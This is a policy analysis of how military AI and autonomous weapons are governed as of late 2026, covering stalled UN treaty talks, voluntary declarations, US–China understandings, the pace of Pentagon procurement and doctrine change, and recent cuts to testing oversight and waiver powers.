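Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2012, and governments began discussing them in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That treaty dates from 1980, and its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The date of the first large-scale use of autonomous weapons is disputed. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts but have not been widely rolled out, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). So there may still be time for an early agreement on these weapons. Armed forces have already used targeting software on a large scale, so it is too late for an early agreement on that, but the talks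 are about autonomous weapons.

In September 2026 the expert group produced, by consensus, elements of a possible agreement. These describe an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and components "operating together". EJIL: Talk! says this could cover a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a third machine attacks, with the roles changing from hour to hour. That would make verification even harder, because an inspector would have to understand the network as well as the weapon. The group had dropped a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. The United States and Russia forced its removal, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

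Political support was broad. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly committee resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The ICRC interpreted the vote as a call to negotiate an instrument. The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the following morning. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules, but the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

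*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night of negotiations. Supporters of a treaty gave up the promise of a protocol and offered to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected at about 2 a.m. By 3:30, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the wording he gives for the outcome matches the news reports.

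The accounts differ more on who was responsible. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian retelling of a Guardian report, diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the American delegates had looked for a compromise. Reuters, as cited in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, also lists Israel as an opponent and puts support for binding rules at around 100 states. Support is hard to count precisely. Antena 3 describes European and NATO states as favouring or open to a protocol, but lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding deal. It also counts China among the states open to a protocol, but in 2022 China proposed banning only weapons that met several conditions, including that nobody could switch them off once they started.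 Such a ban would leave out almost every weapon armies want.

The final mandate lets the expert group develop an instrument over two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The path is formally open, but any country can still veto the next step.

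The same convention banned blinding lasers by consensus in 1995, so the need for consensus alone doesn't explain the failure. The major powers hardly wanted those lasers. Supporters of limits on AI weapons could now negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as happened with mines and cluster munitions, and the size of the General Assembly majority suggests that enough countries would join. Such a treaty would initially leave out some of the countries furthest ahead with these weapons. The mine treaty put some pressure on countries outside it through public disgust at visible injuries, but supporters of an AI treaty would find such evidence harder to collect.

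### Voluntary principles and the summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Its sensible commitments include testing AI for clearly defined uses, having senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, and being able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. More than 50 governments endorsed it, though not China or Russia. It is not legally binding, and nobody is responsible for checking whether governments keep their commitments. It fails the first of the five tests set out at the start and has no provisions for independence or the power to stop fielding.

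A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), begun by the Netherlands and South Korea, has lost support from the major powers:

| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 on the day, 45 by July | No | No |

The first two rows come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school. The newspaper Dawn reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the summit's 20 principles at the time. The list of signatories in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later grew to include Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Turkey, Pakistan and Ukraine. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on it.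 Ukraine signed while fighting a war, so danger alone does not stop a government from endorsing principles. But endorsing these principles demands little of a government, since no one enforces them.

Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but feared they would limit themselves more than their adversaries would. A voluntary text cannot remove that fear unless governments can see what their adversaries are doing. RSIS also gives reasons for the drop in support that have less to do with strategy, including a delay that made the summit lose momentum and poor relations between the United States and Europe. The A Coruña text left out three of the five main recommendations from the summits' own expert commission, among them a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons and a permanent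 forum for dialogue.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was an easy AI limit for the two governments to accept, because leaders have strong reasons to keep that decision for themselves and the American government had already adopted the policy in 2022. Neither side can verify the other's promise, but neither gains much by breaking it. In that respect, the statement is closer to the ban on blinding lasers than a limit on drones would be.

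The statement is also narrow, since it would not prevent a president from personally making the decision based on a false warning from an AI system. Neither government turned it into a wider commitment. When the General Assembly voted in 2025 on a resolution about AI and nuclear weapons, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS.

Donald Trump and Xi went further in November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) "Involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to only starting the system. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council,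 who wants clear limits on which decisions must remain human, told VOA that he expects deadly mistakes to recur until a catastrophe forces governments to reconsider.

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly the same except that the American one uses "SI". Neither defines an incident or mentions the armed forces. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

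The operators of a channel can share only what they know. American companies have no federal duty to report AI safety incidents, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian article. The main American centre for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but it divides that power among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. This lack of information matters most for commercial models. If an American drone strayed towards a Chinese ship, the Pentagon would not need a company to report the incident, though it might hesitate to reveal what had gone wrong.

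| Measure | Does it bind anyone? | Has it begun to operate? |
|---|---|---|
| UN mandate of November 2026 | It sets up talks but limits no weapon | The expert group exists; its new work runs to 2028 |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No | Governments have met to discuss it; nobody checks compliance |
| A Coruña principles, 2026 | No | Only as far as each government applies them |
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | No | It restates policy and created no new procedure |
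| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | No, and it is unwritten | No public sign of it |
| US–China incident channel | The announcements contain no binding terms | Not yet in November 2026 |

Existing law still applies to armed forces that use AI, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants and, for states party to Additional Protocol I, the duty to review new weapons. None of the new measures adds a binding limit.

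The 1963 hotline opened ten weeks after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement. About six weeks after the September announcement, Bessent said that the United States and China "are establishing" the AI channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Once the channel opens, each side will still have to answer when the other calls. The American and Chinese defence ministries already had a direct line in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The Pentagon asked for a call that day, and Beijing declined.

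## How fast armed forces change procurement and doctrine

A government can test its own weapons properly without anyone else's consent. How soon it does so depends partly on how quickly its armed forces can change what they buy, how they fight and who is in charge. Large American weapon programmes take more than a decade to deliver anything usable, but in 2007 the Pentagon took only about seven months to go from a firm decision to mass production of an armoured vehicle.

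### Weapons programmes in peacetime

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes, together worth more than $2.4 trillion. The 43 major programmes that have already delivered a usable first version took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 have not delivered one yet but have given a date, which puts their average at 149 months, or more than 12 years. That average excludes six programmes that have yet to set a new date, mostly because of long delays, so it will probably rise.

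In May 2019 the average time to deliver a large US weapon was 10 years. The Pentagon rewrote its buying rules in January 2020 to emphasise speed, and by June 2025 the average was about 12 years, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). The figures don't yet show that the order to go faster worked for large weapons. They also don't prove that the new rules slowed anything, because the set of programmes changes from year to year and many began before 2020.

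Some delays also reduce the time for testing. In the year before the July 2026 assessment, two programmes officially postponed delivery by more than 12 months. Eight others postponed earlier steps, such as operational testing or the decision to start full production, but mostly kept their delivery dates, which leaves less time to correct problems the tests reveal. The V-22's developers cut their tests under the same schedule pressure.

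The Pentagon has a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, for work that should take no more than five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 middle-tier programmes that GAO examined began with several immature technologies. In most cases, this means nobody had yet shown a prototype working in its real environment. The F-15EX fighter began with mature technology and reached full production within five years. The XM30 infantry vehicle programme took seven years just to identify its critical technologies, several of which turned out to be immature.

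GAO wants programmes to start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon has agreed. Under such a rule, the Army's tank-hunting drone programme would have to prove its image recogniser in field conditions before setting a delivery date. This would remove one of the main reasons for cutting tests short later.

### The mine-resistant vehicle

In Iraq, bombs buried in roads killed many American troops in Humvees, whose flat undersides took the full force of a blast. Since the 1970s, armies in southern Africa had used vehicles with V-shaped hulls, which deflect a blast, and American engineers already had a few for clearing mines. The Pentagon eventually bought vehicles of this type, which it called Mine-Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles, or MRAPs.

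| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 February 2005 | Marine commanders in Iraq urgently request 1,169 vehicles |
| August 2005 | Marine Corps staff in the United States stop processing the request |
| May–July 2006 | Commanders in Iraq ask again, first for 185 vehicles and then for 1,000 more |
| January 2007 | The Pentagon gives contracts to nine companies |
| 2 May 2007 | Robert Gates, the defense secretary, makes MRAPs the Pentagon's highest buying priority |
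| December 2007 | Factories produce more than 1,000 a month |

Twenty-six months passed between the first request for MRAPs and Gates's order, and mass production began seven months later, so most of the delay came before anybody had decided to buy the vehicles in quantity. In 2005 the Marine Corps had chosen Humvees with more armour, which it could get sooner. These offered reasonable protection against bombs beside the road but poor protection against bombs underneath it. Gates later wrote that a newspaper article had drawn his attention to how well the few MRAPs in Iraq were protecting Marines.

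The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2008 that the department had known about the threat and the vehicles years before the 2003 invasion. The purchase therefore qualifies as a forcing event. Once it began, it was quick because companies already had working designs, Congress supplied the money and Gates personally removed obstacles.

Engineers blew up sample mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs) before the Pentagon placed its largest orders, but many other trials took place while factories were already delivering. Troops found that the tall, heavy vehicles rolled over easily. A Marine Corps review counted 66 accidents between November 2007 and June 2008, and nearly 40 of them were rollovers. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued in 2012 that MRAPs had saved no more lives than cheaper vehicles with medium armour. The Pentagon disputed this, and its comparison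 of MRAPs with Humvees was much more favourable to MRAPs.

### Drones in Ukraine

Small drones in Ukraine change even faster, mainly because of jamming. Most of them need a radio link to a pilot, and many use satellite navigation. When one side learns to jam a frequency, the other changes its radios, antennas or software, usually within weeks or a few months. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the success rate of a satellite-guided American artillery shell had fallen from 70% to 6% in six weeks as Russian forces adapted. In 2024 Russian units began flying drones controlled through a long optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect, and Ukrainian units were soon using their own.

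Most of these changes modify a drone already in service, so comparing them with a 12-year weapon programme exaggerates the difference. They are still a serious problem for testers, because the troops might be flying a different version by the time testing ends. At 50 trials a day, testers would need six weeks to run 2,100 trials, which would show a failure rate below about 1 in 700 if none failed.

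A drone unit learns within days whether its new software can get through jamming, but it may never find out that the software is more likely than the old version to mistake a civilian van for an army truck, because few people report such errors from the target.

American forces have also moved quickly when they could send equipment that already worked. In early May, Lee (2026) reported in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* that officials had told ABC News the Army had deployed nearly 10,000 AI-powered drones to the Middle East since the start of the Iran war. Troops in Ukraine had already used these drones extensively.

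### From the Iran rescue to Goldwater–Nichols

Militaries take longer to reform command than to buy equipment, even after a humiliating failure. On 24 April 1980, eight American helicopters set out to rescue hostages in Tehran. Three dropped out because of mechanical trouble and dust, leaving one fewer than the mission needed, so the force abandoned it. As the force prepared to leave its desert landing site, a helicopter hit a transport aircraft, killing eight servicemen.

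Six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway investigated and reported that August. They found that the units from different services had never rehearsed the whole operation together. Secrecy had been so tight that no independent group had tested the plan. The Pentagon put part of the remedy in place quickly, and by December it had a permanent joint headquarters for such missions.

The United States took nearly six and a half years after its failed hostage rescue in Iran in April 1980 to reform the command of its whole military. Each service chief had reason to resist a stronger chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. General David Jones, then the chairman, told Congress in February 1982 that the system did not work. In October 1983 a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut, where the chain of command was long and confused. Two days later American forces invaded Grenada, where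 the services had trouble communicating with each other. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, still opposed a major reorganisation. President Reagan signed the Goldwater–Nichols Act, which made the reforms law, on 1 October 1986.

The act made the chairman the president's principal military adviser and gave regional commanders clearer authority over the forces assigned to them. It also made service in a joint post a general requirement for promotion to general or admiral, though for years the services used waivers to promote many officers without it. A committee advising John Kennedy had proposed the main idea, a more unified command, in 1960. Passing the act took several failures, a chairman willing to criticise his own institution, and legislators who kept working on the subject for years.

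### Three theories of military change

Political scientists have tried to explain why armed forces change, mostly by studying weapons and tactics. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen compared Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. He argued that armed forces tend to keep doing what they know, and that major change usually comes when civilian leaders fear an enemy and intervene, often with the help of dissenting officers. In the late 1930s, for example, British ministers prioritised fighters over the bombers that the Royal Air Force preferred. Kennedy's order for coded locks and Gates's order for MRAPs also came from civilians.

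Posen's theory makes no clear prediction about safety. Civilians who fear an enemy may well demand weapons sooner, as Hegseth does. They are likely to impose early checks only when they also fear the weapon itself, as members of Congress did when they saw allies holding nuclear bombs. If Posen is right, a government that thinks mainly about losing an AI race will often intervene, but rarely to slow anything down.

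Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) argues that respected senior officers drive peacetime change more than civilians or dissenters do. They do it by creating careers for younger officers in a new way of fighting, as Admiral William Moffett did for American naval aviation in the 1920s. A 1926 law reserved command of aircraft carriers for aviators, so an ambitious young officer could learn to fly without giving up hope of high rank. Such a change can take a generation because the young officers have to rise through the ranks.

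Rosen's theory implies that safety checks will last if the people who carry them out can reach senior posts. Rickover's nuclear programme offered its engineers and submarine officers that kind of career. A service that doesn't promote its testers would get weaker checks, even with the same rules. Rosen also argued that forces at war struggle to innovate because they keep using old measures of success. For example, an army that counts only destroyed enemy vehicles will not notice if its drones are hitting more civilian ones.

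Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that an innovation spreads slowly if it costs a lot or requires armed forces to reorganise. Aircraft carriers do both, and few navies have mastered them. Cost doesn't explain why militaries are slow to adopt safety checks, because filling the seven vacant posts in the responsible AI office would cost the Pentagon almost nothing. But a rigorous check requires reorganisation, because it gives somebody outside the programme the power to block it. Horowitz's theory suggests that militaries will accept software corrections and checklists sooner than an independent veto. The Patriot's clock correction and SUBSAFE fit this pattern.

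None of the three books is about safety measures, and each rests on a small number of cases. More than one of their explanations can apply to the same reform. Through the Goldwater–Nichols Act, civilians intervened, as Posen would expect, to change the promotion rules, which Rosen considered decisive. A similar law for AI might require officers in the new robotics careers to serve in a test organisation before they could command.

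### GenAI.mil and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Horowitz would expect GenAI.mil to spread quickly, because staff can use it on computers they already have and no unit has to reorganise. The Pentagon launched the portal in December 2025. According to a Pentagon release that Lee quotes, more than 1.3 million people, over a third of the workforce, had used it by the start of May 2026. That figure includes people who tried it once, so it doesn't show how many depend on it. GenAI.mil could have been in use for two years by the January 2028 deadline for assessing major AI systems.

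Drones take longer to introduce because forces need people to operate and repair them. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt and proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November with these dates:

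| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Have the command ready for its first operations |

This is fast compared with US Special Operations Command, which opened in 1987, seven years after the Iran rescue attempt that led Congress to create it. It is also feasible. National Law Review explains that a president can set up a command under existing law and must notify Congress within 60 days. Only the commander needs Senate confirmation, although the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the defense secretary will probably delegate powers he already has.

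The weapons may be harder to deliver on time. On 1 October the acting secretary of the Army ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats and other systems by fiscal 2028, which begins on the day the new command should be ready. If these programmes run late, as most large ones do, their managers will be tempted to shorten the trials to meet the deadline.

None of the milestones in Vincent's account concerns testing. In Rosen's view, the instruction on careers matters most, because officers whose promotion depends on autonomous weapons will defend them long after Hegseth has gone. The command's official mission also includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy equipment for less than it costs the enemy. That is a sensible military aim, but it leaves out the same things as counting destroyed vehicles does.

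Section 917 of the Senate committee's draft defence bill would authorise a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with its own budget line, dedicated career paths and operational test authority. The House bill has no such provision. The command could develop testers who understand drones and schedule trials without competing with aircraft and missiles for range time. But the Arms Control Association reports that it would also be responsible for preparing forces, joint training and writing doctrine. Its commander would therefore judge whether drones work while also wanting them and deciding how to use them.

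This arrangement could still count as independent if somebody outside the command reviewed its results. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's independent test office ensure that covered systems work against adaptive enemies. However, GAO has found that staff cuts since May 2025 limit the depth and breadth of that office's oversight. With fewer staff, the office would probably have to accept many of the command's own conclusions.

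### The 2026 change to targeting doctrine

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine, Joint Publication 3-60, *Joint Targeting*, had opened the way to fully autonomous systems. Doctrine is official guidance on how forces should fight. The Pentagon approved the document in April. According to NDTV, it is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the only public edition dates from 2018. Outsiders can therefore judge the change only from the passages Bloomberg quoted.

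The strongest of these, from a new chapter on the future of targeting, is that faster warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025), the manual for writing such publications, bases doctrine on what forces can already do and uses "futures" chapters for possible challenges. The sentence is thus a forecast and does not authorise anyone to field such a system. An autonomous weapon would still fall under Directive 3000.09, which Trump's June memo also made subject to yearly review, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes.

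Other, more cautious passages warn against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and hold commanders responsible whatever automated tool they use. The revised publication also calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not provide them. Even a forecast can have practical effects, because the military draws on joint publications for the list of tasks it uses to train and set requirements, and officers who expect full autonomy may start to ask for it.

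Changing doctrine takes less time than delivering a weapon. The manual, issued in November 2025, sets a 300-day process for a full revision and a 100-day one for a smaller change. A general or admiral on the Joint Staff can approve a publication at this level without a vote in Congress. The services, the combatant commands and a few other bodies vote when they disagree about the wording, but the independent test office has no vote. A spokesperson said the revision had taken several years, but its chapter on AI may be much newer than the rest because the manual also introduced the futures chapters.

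Training has been slower to change, at least in its written syllabus. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) dates from August, four months after the revision, but no lesson or exercise in the ten-day course has AI or autonomy in its title or stated objective. The course allots one hour to the law of war and one to estimating harm to civilians. Instructors may still discuss AI during lessons, and they review the material whenever their references change, so this gap could close quickly.

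Troops do not always wait for doctrine to change. The Army added lessons from Ukraine to its main operations manual in March 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion, according to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’*. In the meantime, units share new methods through bulletins such as the *Latest Tactical Bulletin* from ALSSA, a joint office that collects tactics from the services. These bulletins are for training and exercises only and are not approved doctrine. They spread useful methods early, but they could also spread a careless use of AI before anyone had formally reviewed it.

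### Whether an order can speed up testing

Government orders sped up the buying of MRAPs and GenAI.mil because companies already had a product to sell, but such orders did not shorten the average weapon programme after 2020. Much military AI also starts as a commercial product, so militaries will probably buy it quickly too. People who worry about haste sometimes assume that a government can order faster buying but not more testing capacity, and the evidence supports only part of this.

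Senior officials could also remove some obstacles to testing by rewriting policies, without building new test ranges. In its 2025 review, GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using detailed digital models of the product, and asking users for their views throughout. The policies for software and urgent purchases included parts of these practices, but the policies for major programmes and the middle tier, where most of the money goes, largely did not.

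Simple obstacles can waste a lot of time. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* reports that Air Force officials had trouble promptly getting digital data on the T-7A, a new training jet, and that cybersecurity rules made it hard to transfer large files. A contract that guaranteed access to the data would have helped. But an order to change also has to overcome resistance. The Pentagon rejected the review's recommendation to require the Navy to write agreements with users about how they would give feedback during tests.

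GAO also disputes that testing causes most of the delays programme officials blame on it. Tests often reveal that the original plan was unrealistic. More testers would not fix unrealistic plans, though they might reveal the problem earlier.

Testing capacity is harder to judge from the review, because GAO examined policies and did not count testers or ranges. GAO's July 2026 assessment is more worrying, because most of the programmes it surveyed reported problems with their acquisition workforce, and most were not replacing staff who left. Project Agincourt could add to the testing work because, according to MeriTalk, its leaders want commanders in each region to choose their own mix of drones. If each type of drone needed the 60-day trial described earlier, testing six types in turn would occupy one range for 360 days, and each new version could need further trials.

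Military leaders can cut testing and engineering capacity much faster than they can build it. In May 2025 Hegseth told the independent test office to drop any work that the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. In his November 2025 memo on buying weapons, he called for less test oversight and modern test infrastructure. Oversight can be reduced at once, while the infrastructure takes years to build. The Navy's trouble in rebuilding its submarine engineering staff after 1998 suggests that replacing skilled people is slow even when there is money to hire them.

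The MRAP programme could test and buy vehicles in the same year partly because its most important test was simple. Engineers could explode a charge under a vehicle and measure the effect on the dummies inside, and a hull that passed in Maryland would behave much the same in Iraq. An image recogniser that passes its tests may not work as well elsewhere. Testers could collect examples of foreign vehicles, lighting conditions and enemy tricks before a war, but this would take staff and years of work, and if they started only after fighting began, they could not make up the lost time.

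## Rules, staff and waivers for military AI since 2018

The Pentagon opened its first central AI office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, in 2018, so it has had eight years to write safety rules and hire people to apply them. It wrote the main rules fairly early, without an AI disaster forcing it to, but most of them are department policy rather than law. Since 2025 the Pentagon has cut back testing oversight that Congress does not require and let a new board waive requirements that are not set by law.

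### Ethical principles and tenets

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The Pentagon then asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, to propose ethical principles for AI. In February 2020 Mark Esper, then the defense secretary, adopted five, which say that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last matters most for safety, because it requires that people be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

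Esper's memo did not give anyone a budget or the power to refuse a system. The principles gained some force in 2023, when the revised Directive 3000.09 made consistency with them a condition for approving autonomous weapons, but they are still advice for most other military AI.

In May 2021 the deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, issued six tenets for putting the principles into practice, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. The Pentagon argued that responsible AI would speed up adoption because troops would use systems they trusted. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar argument to Military Times, saying responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI". This is partly true, but it left the staff responsible for the tenets with two jobs. Officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division was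 supposed to build trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and also to streamline policy and regulatory barriers. These jobs can conflict, because staff who have to remove barriers are badly placed to impose new ones on a programme.

The division also ran a working council where the services and agencies could compare problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn from others while it built its own oversight system, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter that sets out who does what or how often it should meet.

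Without a charter, no one is required to notice if the meetings stop. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, had raised the wider problem at a hearing in May 2025, when he said the Pentagon had plenty of senior officials but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

### Directive 3000.09 as policy

Directive 3000.09 is much stronger than the tenets because officials can use it to stop a weapon. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 had already shown how a largely automatic weapon could kill friendly pilots, but the Pentagon issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, before any of the future autonomous weapons it was written for had caused a comparable accident.

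The 2023 revision kept the central requirement that commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It added the working group that advises on reviews and spelled out when a modified weapon needs a new review, which strengthened checks after fielding. It also exempted weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, so fewer kinds of weapon need review.

The directive's main weakness is that a defense secretary can change it, including the senior review, without a vote in Congress. To protect the review, Congress would have to write it into law, as the Senate committee has proposed.

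### The cuts to the test office

Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because legislators did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. The Senate must confirm the director, who reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. By law, a major programme must complete operational testing before it enters full production. The office is more independent of the people who want the systems than any other American office that checks military AI.

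In December 2024 the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Less than six months later, Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He said an internal review had found redundant work that no law required and that slowed weapons delivery. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

The services have their own test agencies, so some of the office's work probably repeated theirs. But the saving is small compared with the spending the office protects. GAO values the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes at more than $2.4 trillion, and a failure that wasted a thousandth of that would cancel out eight years of savings.

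The cut probably also affects AI more than fighter jets. If the office does only the testing the law requires, it will still test major programmes such as fighter jets. But much military AI enters service as commercial software or cheap drones, which often fall outside those programmes. According to National Law Review, developmental testing in Project Agincourt is likely to involve the Pentagon's small portfolio office for uncrewed systems, which also recommends how much the services should invest in those systems.

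### The Barrier Removal Board

The Department of War's January 2026 strategy required the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board. The board meets monthly and may waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning those not set by an act of Congress. If it cannot remove an obstacle, it can escalate the matter for immediate resolution.

Few checks on military AI come from statutes. The ethical principles, the tenets and most guidance on developmental testing are policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive any of them. It's less clear whether it could waive the senior review of autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, only the deputy secretary can waive that review, but the strategy contains no exception for the directive, and Hegseth outranks the deputy secretary. If the board claimed this power, the law requiring the Pentagon to tell Congress about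 waivers of the review might still apply.

The under secretary in charge of the board also oversees developmental testing and signs the first approval of an autonomous weapon. Since August 2025 the chief digital and AI officer, whose office includes the Responsible AI Division, has reported to this under secretary instead of directly to the deputy secretary. The leaders of the seven pace-setting projects report monthly to the under secretary on the projects' speed. One official therefore hears every complaint about delay, supervises many of the people whose checks cause it, and can waive those checks.

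There is a good case for such a board. Old requirements pile up, and a manager who needs six approvals from six offices may have nobody to ask whether all of them are still useful. A board could quickly end duplication like that in Courtney's example, where the Navy had to evaluate an Air Force engine model from scratch. A formal board is also better than quietly granting exceptions, provided that it keeps records.

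The strategy does not require the board to keep any rules in place, publish its decisions or set an end date for a waiver. The Pentagon's counter-drone memo, which also covers systems without AI, requires a signed explanation from officials who refuse a request. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the memo also requires the requester to notify Hegseth's front office, according to ExecutiveGov. An official who is unsure about a test result will find it much easier to approve than to refuse or wait.

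### The 30-day target and the new "responsible AI"

The strategy also calls for troops to get the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Hegseth argues that models improve so quickly that the Pentagon shouldn't be using ones that are "months or years old". Fast delivery also has a safety benefit, since a force that can install a new model in 30 days can install a corrected one too. But the 30 days start when a company releases a model, regardless of how much the Pentagon's testers know about it by then.

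The testing workload grows with the number of suppliers. If the Pentagon buys from four companies and each releases a new model every two months, it will have 24 models a year to test, or about one every 15 days. If each test takes the full 30 days, testers will always have two under way and no time to go back to a model already in use.

Hegseth redefined responsible AI under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". His definition bars the Pentagon from using models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and requires it to use models free from supplier policies that limit lawful military uses. He gave officials 90 days to establish benchmarks for objectivity and 180 days to start putting "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

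Truthfulness matters for safety because an intelligence summary that leaves out awkward facts can mislead a commander. But a model free of ideology can still be unreliable, and Hegseth's definition omits reliability, traceability and the power to switch a system off. He did not cancel the 2020 principles or the 2021 tenets, but he told the chief digital and AI officer to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy, so their future is uncertain.

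The Pentagon has since written detailed contract rules for the first part of the definition. Guidance issued in October 2026 gives a company 15 business days to respond to a written notice that its language model may have broken the rules on truthfulness or neutrality, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Officials can also ask for information about training, evaluations and safeguards. The rules implement a presidential order, and officials can adapt the wording to each purchase. They show that the Pentagon can write a binding duty to correct AI, with a deadline and a penalty, within a year of deciding to do so.

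### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It replaced Joe Biden's memorandum from October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Guidance accompanying Biden's memorandum had banned some uses of AI and set minimum practices for risky ones, including testing before use. Trump also rescinded that guidance and gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for AI in national security systems.

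The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under the assurance pillar, agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must put it through "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The definitions are fairly demanding. A robust system, for example, maintains its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", so testers would need to go beyond the conditions in the written requirement.

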